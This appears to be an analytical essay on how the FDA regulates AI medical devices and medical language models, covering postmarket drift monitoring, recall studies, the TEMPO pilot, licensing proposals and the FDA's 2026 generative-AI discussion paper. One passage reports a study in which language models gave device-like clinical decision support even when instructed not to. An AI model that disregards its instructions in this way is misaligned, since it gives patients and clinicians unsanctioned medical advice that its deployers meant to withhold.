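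These powers fit AI devices less well than the chapter suggests. The withdrawal power applies to premarket approvals, which few AI devices have, and the accreditation provision concerns review before sale. The FDA can order a recall of a cleared device that would probably cause serious harm or death, but a gradual loss of sensitivity might not meet that standard. Congress never explicitly told the FDA to carry out DESI either, but the Supreme Court accepted it. After *Loper Bright*, judges would probably look harder for a mandate in the statute. Herder and Cortez say the FDA might want clearer authority from Congress.

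Herder and Cortez expect manufacturers to sue, and they worry about financial conflicts of interest, which have been a persistent problem on the FDA's advisory committees. Scientists also disagree about how much weight to give different kinds of real-world evidence and when that evidence should lead an agency to act. Private certification has a spotty record. Herder and Cortez mention Boeing, which the Federal Aviation Administration allowed to certify its own 737 Max aircraft before the crashes, though self-certification is a worse arrangement than the one they propose. They want the third parties to publish their data and analyses, and the government to keep enforcing the rules as a backstop. In *Designing Medical Device Regulations*, the book's editors, Cohen, Minssen and colleagues (2022), wondered whether the question marks in the chapter's title expressed hope or doubt.

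### Software that changes every month

DESI could take two decades because a pill stays the same, so a finding from 1969 still applied in 1975. But if a company updates its software every month, a panel that deliberates for a year will be judging a version that is a dozen updates old.

Frequent updates also leave little evidence about each version. The hospital in the screening example sees about 42 people with the disease in a month. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the cases it missed that month would rise from about four to about eight, which could easily be chance. Across twenty such hospitals, missed cases would rise from about 83 to about 167, which is very unlikely to be chance. This is a good reason for a national network, provided that every hospital runs the same version and somebody follows up the negative results. Even then, many of the missed diagnoses would be discovered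 only after that version had been replaced.

The proposal therefore needs adapting for software. Outside experts could agree on performance measures in advance, record which software version produced each result, and alert the FDA when performance falls below a set minimum. For a device with a change control plan, the plan's acceptance criteria could serve as that minimum. Herder and Cortez did not propose this adaptation, but it keeps their main idea that someone other than the maker should produce and judge the evidence.

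The FDA has authorized far fewer AI devices than the drugs DESI covered, so their number alone would not prevent a similar review. But there is very little evidence to review. The title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) gives its main finding. Herder and Cortez are therefore right to want outsiders to run studies as well as read the literature, which is all the DESI panels did.

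### Recalls and adverse-event reports

Recalls are the most visible sign of trouble after sale, though a recall may mean correcting a product rather than removing it. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. But one device could have many recall events, so a few products may account for much of the 43%.

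Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They suggest that clearances lapse unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. This would be a more direct answer than DESI 2.0 to the FDA's reluctance to penalize delay, because a clearance would end automatically if the study were late.

The link between missing evidence and recalls is less certain than that result implies. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices and found that 43 were recalled, half of them within about 15 months of authorization. In its model, devices with missing information about clinical studies had a 39% higher hazard of recall than devices with such studies. But the 95% interval ran from a 16% reduction to a 3.5-fold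 increase, so the data are compatible with no effect. Both teams used the FDA's list as it stood in 2024, and their samples largely overlap.

Ren and colleagues found a much stronger association with hardware. The hazard of recall was more than four times as high for devices that combined software with hardware as for standalone software, which suggests that some recalls of "AI devices" have little to do with the AI. Manufacturers also recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reports of problems with use, compared with 31 of the other 872. This estimate is uncertain too, but it is a reason to monitor how clinicians use a program as well as how accurate it is.

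*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports recalls for 5.8% of AI devices cleared through July 2023 and adverse events for 5.2%. Both rates are lower than those for other devices cleared by 510(k). This may mean that AI devices are safer or that people are worse at noticing when they fail.

The FDA's database of adverse-event reports could not settle the question. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 cleared AI devices and found that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Every report lacked the location of the event, and 73% omitted whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. The database's main categories are malfunction, injury and death, and both reports in the death category concerned users of a glucose monitor whose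 families did not attribute the death to it.

Drift fits these categories poorly. In the screening example, the program runs normally and the patients it misses go home reassured, so nobody knows there is anything to report.

### The FDA's work on monitoring

In its September 2025 request for comment, the FDA acknowledged that companies test many AI devices on past data or static benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments." It asked hospitals, companies and others which measures they use, where they get their data, what prompts a closer look, and how they respond when performance declines. The agency said the request was for discussion only and proposed no change in policy.

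Device makers replied that the FDA already has the tools it needs. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the trade association AdvaMed warned against unnecessary regulatory burden and pointed to the existing rules on manufacturers' quality systems. Those rules require makers to investigate complaints. But complaints depend on someone noticing a problem, so the rules would be a poor way to find the missed patients in the example.

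The FDA went a little further in draft guidance from 2025, which says that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan," as quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device center, said the agency was considering comments before issuing a final version. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance among the center's priorities for 2026, but describes them as yet to come. For now, the FDA's general policy on drift consists of a draft and a set of questions. This resembles the pattern Cortez describes, though it is far too early to compare this draft with the one that lasted 18 years.

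### Whether the FDA has the staff

Monitoring of this kind needs statisticians, engineers and clinicians, and the FDA has lost many employees. In the *JAMA* article *The FDA's Crisis is Everyone's Crisis*, Zettler and Cortez (2025) report that the Department of Health and Human Services fired roughly 700 FDA employees in February 2025, including people who oversaw device safety, then called some of them back. On April 1, it fired about 3,500, nearly 20% of the agency's staff. The administration also told agencies to hire no more than one person for every four who left.

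Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA when it began Pre-Cert, describes lasting damage to the agency in *Making the FDA Great Again*. He writes that about half of the roughly 100 clinical reviewers in its cancer center have left since January 2025. Neither article gives the number of staff who now monitor AI devices, so the size of the loss there is unclear. But Herder and Cortez thought the FDA's resources for enforcing postmarket requirements were inadequate even before these cuts.

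The FDA created DESI partly because it was short of staff, so the cuts strengthen the case for outside reviewers. But the cuts also make the plan harder to carry out, because FDA staff must still read the recommendations, check the reviewers for conflicts of interest, and defend a withdrawal in court. If the agency has too few people to do this, the recommendations will go unused.

### TEMPO

The FDA has begun letting some devices reach patients before it authorizes them, while it considers how to monitor devices. It announced the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot on December 5, 2025, according to Mondaq's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices*. The pilot accompanies ACCESS, a Medicare payment program for chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure, back pain and depression.

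According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a US manufacturer may ask the agency not to enforce the requirement for premarket authorization when it offers a device for care under ACCESS. The request may also cover the rules on investigational devices, informed consent and ethics review. The device must not pose a potential for serious risk, and patients use it alongside treatment that a clinician supervises. In return, the manufacturer collects and reports data on patients' outcomes, and the FDA expects it to apply for authorization eventually. The agency plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

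On July 22, 2026, the FDA selected Dexcom as the pilot's first participant for the company's Glucose Health Program, which combines health data with tailored guidance and "AI insights" and is also meant to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. The FDA has not yet evaluated the program's effectiveness for these uses, according to its *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026). The agency appears to have named no other participant since, and it has published no results.

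TEMPO goes further than Pre-Cert, which left ordinary review in place for products during the pilot. TEMPO also keeps the arrangement Herder and Cortez wanted to change, in which the manufacturer collects the data and the FDA judges them. Medicare may provide a partial outside check, since ACCESS rewards measurable improvements in health. But the FDA's list of useful information for applicants includes performance goals and a statistical plan and doesn't mention a comparison group. Without one, it will be hard to tell whether patients improved because of the device or would have improved anyway.

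The hardest decision will come if a participant's data are late or disappointing. The FDA would then have to start enforcing the law against a product that patients already use and Medicare helps pay for. Its record on postmarket studies of drugs suggests it would hesitate.

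## Treating medical language models as both practitioners and products

In *Chat M.D.* (2026), Cortez proposes overseeing medical large language models by combining the licensing of people with the regulation of products, which US law usually keeps apart. Large language models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer questions in ordinary language. People can ask one about a rash, a drug interaction and a blood test in the same conversation, whereas a program that reads retinal photographs has a single use, which its maker specifies when applying to the FDA.

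### Why language models fit device law even less well

Reviewers have traditionally tested medical software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA conceded that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for such testing of generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

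Most chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on the same day. A language model may therefore not count as locked in the FDA's sense, even if its maker has frozen it and it learns nothing from use. Testers have to repeat their questions because of this variation. If a model gives dangerous advice an average of once in every 50 times it is asked a question, a tester who asks once will miss the problem 98% of the time, and one who asks 50 times will still miss it more than a third of the time.

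Device law also depends on what the maker intends. The maker of a general-purpose model can disclaim medical purposes, but the model's output may not match the disclaimer. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, from a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a study by Gary Weissman and colleagues in which language models gave device-like decision support even when told not to. They did so most often in simulated emergencies. Under FDA guidance at the time, software that advised clinicians in an emergency counted as a device because clinicians would have no time to check its reasoning.

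### Already a device, or never one

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on health records that users upload. OpenAI says it does not intend the product for diagnosis or treatment, but Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that it is still a medical device. The FDA can infer intended use from a product's design and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it, as well as from advertising. In their view, if a health chatbot has nothing to stop people from seeking a diagnosis, its maker intends it for diagnosis.

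The health records make this argument stronger than it would be for an ordinary chatbot, because a company that invites people to upload test results should expect them to ask for a diagnosis. But a missing safeguard is weaker evidence of intent than a feature built to diagnose. If foreseeable use were enough, a search engine might also be a medical device. Martin and Peile also want the FDA to be required to act, which would probably take new legislation because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally cannot review the agency's decision not to enforce the law.

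Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that AI does not belong under device law. Kim traces the error to the 1980s, when the FDA decided to treat medical software as a device, and likens that decision to classifying methods for peeling potatoes as kitchen appliances. Machine-learned models are even less like devices, because they consist of statistical relationships instead of explicit instructions. Kim considers three options: reforming the device rules, regulating medical AI as a drug, and creating a new FDA center for it.

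Kim is persuasive about 510(k) clearance, since it is hard to say what would make a model trained on millions of documents "substantially equivalent" to an older program. The conceptual argument is weaker, because when Congress excluded some software from the definition of a device in 2016, it evidently assumed that other software could be a device. The FDA would therefore probably need new legislation to move medical AI out of the device category. Drug law would impose stronger requirements for clinical trials, but it suits changing products even less well than device law does. A new center could write rules for software that changes, though it would still have to decide which chatbots count as medical.

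### Standards without law

Cortez asks how to make standards binding, leaving aside whether the models should be labelled practitioners or products. AI guidelines now recommend hundreds of standards, such as transparency, trustworthiness and safety, and he observes that scholars mostly debate which ones suit AI models and seldom explain how to turn them into law. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of chatbots that give patients health information, supports him. It found that the literature mentioned legal considerations only briefly.

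In the abstract of *Chat M.D.*, Cortez suggests treating language models like "nascent medical professionals," who must meet minimum standards of competence and responsibility. He would also hold them to measurable standards of safety and performance, as regulators do with products. Payment incentives and legal liability would back these standards, and the law would treat models on a par with others who diagnose and treat patients. He suggests that this approach could build on existing frameworks for ensuring quality in medicine. In his curriculum vitae, Cortez (2025) lists a chapter on "responsibility" for medical AI in the United States, due in 2026, and a 2022 article on licensure law in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

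Hospital accreditation shows how payment could be used to enforce a standard. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has issued guidance on AI with an industry coalition. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), hospitals should ask vendors for data on bias, test tools on local data and audit them regularly. These practices are not yet conditions of accreditation. Many hospitals rely on accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments, so few could ignore the guidance if the Joint Commission made it a condition. But this pressure works only on tools that hospitals or insurers pay for, and people who use a chatbot at home pay its developer directly or pay nothing.

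That developer could be held liable, but the two halves of Cortez's comparison lead to different lawsuits. A malpractice claim depends on whether a professional took reasonable care, while a product claim depends on whether the product was defective. Liability also depends on the type of FDA review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state claims about the safety of devices with premarket approval. Claims about devices cleared by 510(k) can usually proceed, under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). If the FDA required premarket approval for language models because of their risks, it would therefore weaken the liability that Cortez wants to use.

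### Licensing a model

Other scholars have developed the comparison with professionals in more detail. CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, from a health policy center at Harvard Law School, describes a proposal by four experts to require developers to obtain a license for a base model, the general system on which companies build particular products. The license would define the model's scope of practice. The model would have to reach minimum scores, complete a period of supervised practice in an accredited clinical setting, and undergo surveillance that might include regular retesting. A table in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* calls the supervised period an AI "residency." HealthExec's *Call gets louder to license medical GenAI like any human healthcare professional* describes one division of labor in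 which the FDA would do the first assessment, sparing developers 50 state applications, and state medical boards would then take over.

Not everyone who likes the comparison wants a license with legal force. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* reports that Patel, who works at Google, and Blumenthal recommend a system like the training and lifelong oversight of clinicians, but they call it "an oversight mechanism" and expressly not a regulatory scheme. Unless failure had some legal consequence, their proposal would add to the standards that Cortez thinks lack legal backing.

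A medical license makes sense because the person who passed the examination is the same person who later treats patients. Doctors' skills change slowly, and the fear of losing their careers gives them a reason to be careful. A company can replace a model overnight under the same name, and the threat of suspension cannot deter a model. The penalty therefore has to fall on the company, which is a good reason to pair competence standards with liability.

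Models also differ from doctors in scale. A doctor who has 3,000 consultations a year and makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 makes about three such mistakes a year. A model with the same error rate makes about 10,000 in ten million consultations, and many of them may be the same mistake, because every copy has the same weaknesses. But one correction can reach every copy, and a model can answer thousands of examination questions in an afternoon.

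Grading those answers is harder. To show with 95% confidence that a model gives dangerous advice in fewer than one case in 1,000, an examiner needs about 3,000 varied cases with no dangerous answers. If two clinicians each spend five minutes on every answer, grading takes 500 hours of their time. With monthly updates, that becomes 6,000 hours a year, or roughly three full-time clinicians for one model. The examiner would also need new cases each time, since developers may have trained the model on the old ones. A shorter examination could focus on what the update was meant to change, but updating a general-purpose model can affect its answers on unrelated subjects, so the examiner would still need a broad sample.

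Another language model could do much of the grading. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, suggests that people grade 1,000 of 10,000 reports and train a model to grade from then on. At that ratio, the 500 hours would fall to 50. The FDA's paper raises the possibility of using such graders if they are independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. Independence helps, but two models trained on much the same medical literature may make the same mistake, in which case the grader will mark a wrong answer as correct.

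### How good the models are

Cortez starts from the premise that language models have sometimes been unreliable, unpredictable and unsafe. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in the journal *Science*, and Microsoft AI described the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for physicians.

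A system can make enough mistakes to hurt people and still make fewer than physicians do. In 100 of the emergency cases, the system would be wrong about 20 times and the physicians about 53 times. If results in real clinics were anything like this, a rule that kept such a system from patients until it stopped making mistakes would probably do more harm than good.

Patients may not get the benefit of that ability when they use a chatbot on their own. In the randomized trial *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 people assessed ten medical scenarios, some with a language model and others with their usual sources. The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the comparison group. The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are far behind current models, so its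 figures are weak evidence of how accurate chatbots are today. The trial still shows the risk of testing models alone, which would have missed this problem.

This evidence makes the product half of Cortez's proposal more important than the professional half. A minimum standard based on what a new doctor can do is becoming easy for the best systems to meet, so regulators learn less and less from a passing result. They would learn more by measuring how often the model misses an emergency, how much its answers vary, and whether its users make better decisions.

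### The FDA's August 2026 paper

The FDA is considering something close to Cortez's combination. Its announcement describes a possible "competency assessment," inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated. Before sale, the maker would first test the device on standard benchmarks outside the clinic and then confirm that it works as intended in clinical use. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is for discussion only. The agency says the paper proposes no change in policy and does not address whether existing law would allow these approaches. The FDA took comments until October 19, 2026.

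The amount of evidence the FDA requires would depend on what the software does and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. In examples Innolitics gives from the paper, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department carries a lot, even though both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make firm advice any less directive. Because a conversation can move from general information to advice, the FDA would assess whole, realistic exchanges. It would also count excessive caution as a failure, so a chatbot could not pass by sending everyone to the hospital.

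The benchmarks would cover ten areas, including clinical knowledge, dose calculations, recognition of emergencies and consistency across repeated runs. Clinical confirmation could mean testing the device on past patients' data, running it alongside ordinary care with its answers hidden, or having actors pose as patients. Testing with actors might have caught the failure in the randomized trial. Only some devices would need a prospective study.

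For questions without a single correct answer, the FDA might compare a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice." The choice matters because a device that was right half the time on emergency cases like Microsoft's would beat the physicians in that study, though few people would call it safe.

The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model on its own, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This is sounder than licensing a base model, because the same model can behave quite differently once a company gives it new instructions or connects it to other data. But a device maker may not control when the developer changes the model. The FDA asks whether contracts and technical controls could help, and suggests that developers might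 voluntarily file confidential information about their models for device makers to cite. A device maker would be safest with a contractual right to keep using the version it tested. The maker could rerun the same benchmarks on a modified device, perhaps under a change control plan.

The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favors this, partly because it would save device makers money. Kim distrusts the whole trend because of the FDA's record on monitoring. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the device center has been reluctant to make this trade in practice, although earlier guidance allowed it. She also points out that the paper does not explain how makers should write the design requirements from which acceptance criteria follow. The omission is serious because a benchmark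 score means little until someone decides what score is good enough.

Covington notes that the paper leaves open which generative AI functions are devices, so it does not resolve the dispute over ChatGPT Health. Formal guidance could take years. Covington points out that the FDA authorized its first change control plans in 2020, well before Congress or any final guidance addressed them. Policy on language models may also develop through decisions on individual products.

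### UpDoc

In one of those decisions, the FDA cleared UpDoc's diabetes software by 510(k) on December 23, 2025. According to Innolitics, the software uses a language model to talk with the patient and fixed rules to determine the dose, all under a clinician's supervision.

The design divides the work much as Cortez's proposal divides the standards. Testers can check the dosing rules as they would any locked program, by entering the full range of glucose readings and comparing each dose with the correct one. The conversation needs a test more like one given to a clinician. Suppose a patient reports a glucose reading of 60, which is dangerously low, and the model records it as 160. The rules, applied correctly to the wrong reading, would raise the insulin dose when the patient needs less. Tests of the rules alone would miss this error, so the maker has to test the whole system.

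Updates are also easier to manage. If the company replaces the language model, the dosing rules stay the same, so a new examination can focus on whether the model records readings correctly, detects warning signs and stays within its task. This is far more practical than re-examining a general chatbot on all of medicine.

But UpDoc's design achieves this by keeping the medical decision away from the language model. MAI-DxO is valuable because it makes such decisions. It chooses the questions and tests and then the diagnosis, and no fixed protocol could replace that. The clearance also matters for these more ambitious systems because later applicants can use UpDoc's software as a predicate. One company might claim equivalence for a model that adjusts the protocol slightly, and the next for a model that adjusts it a little more. If the FDA accepts each step, a language model could be setting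 doses before the agency has decided how competent such a model must be.
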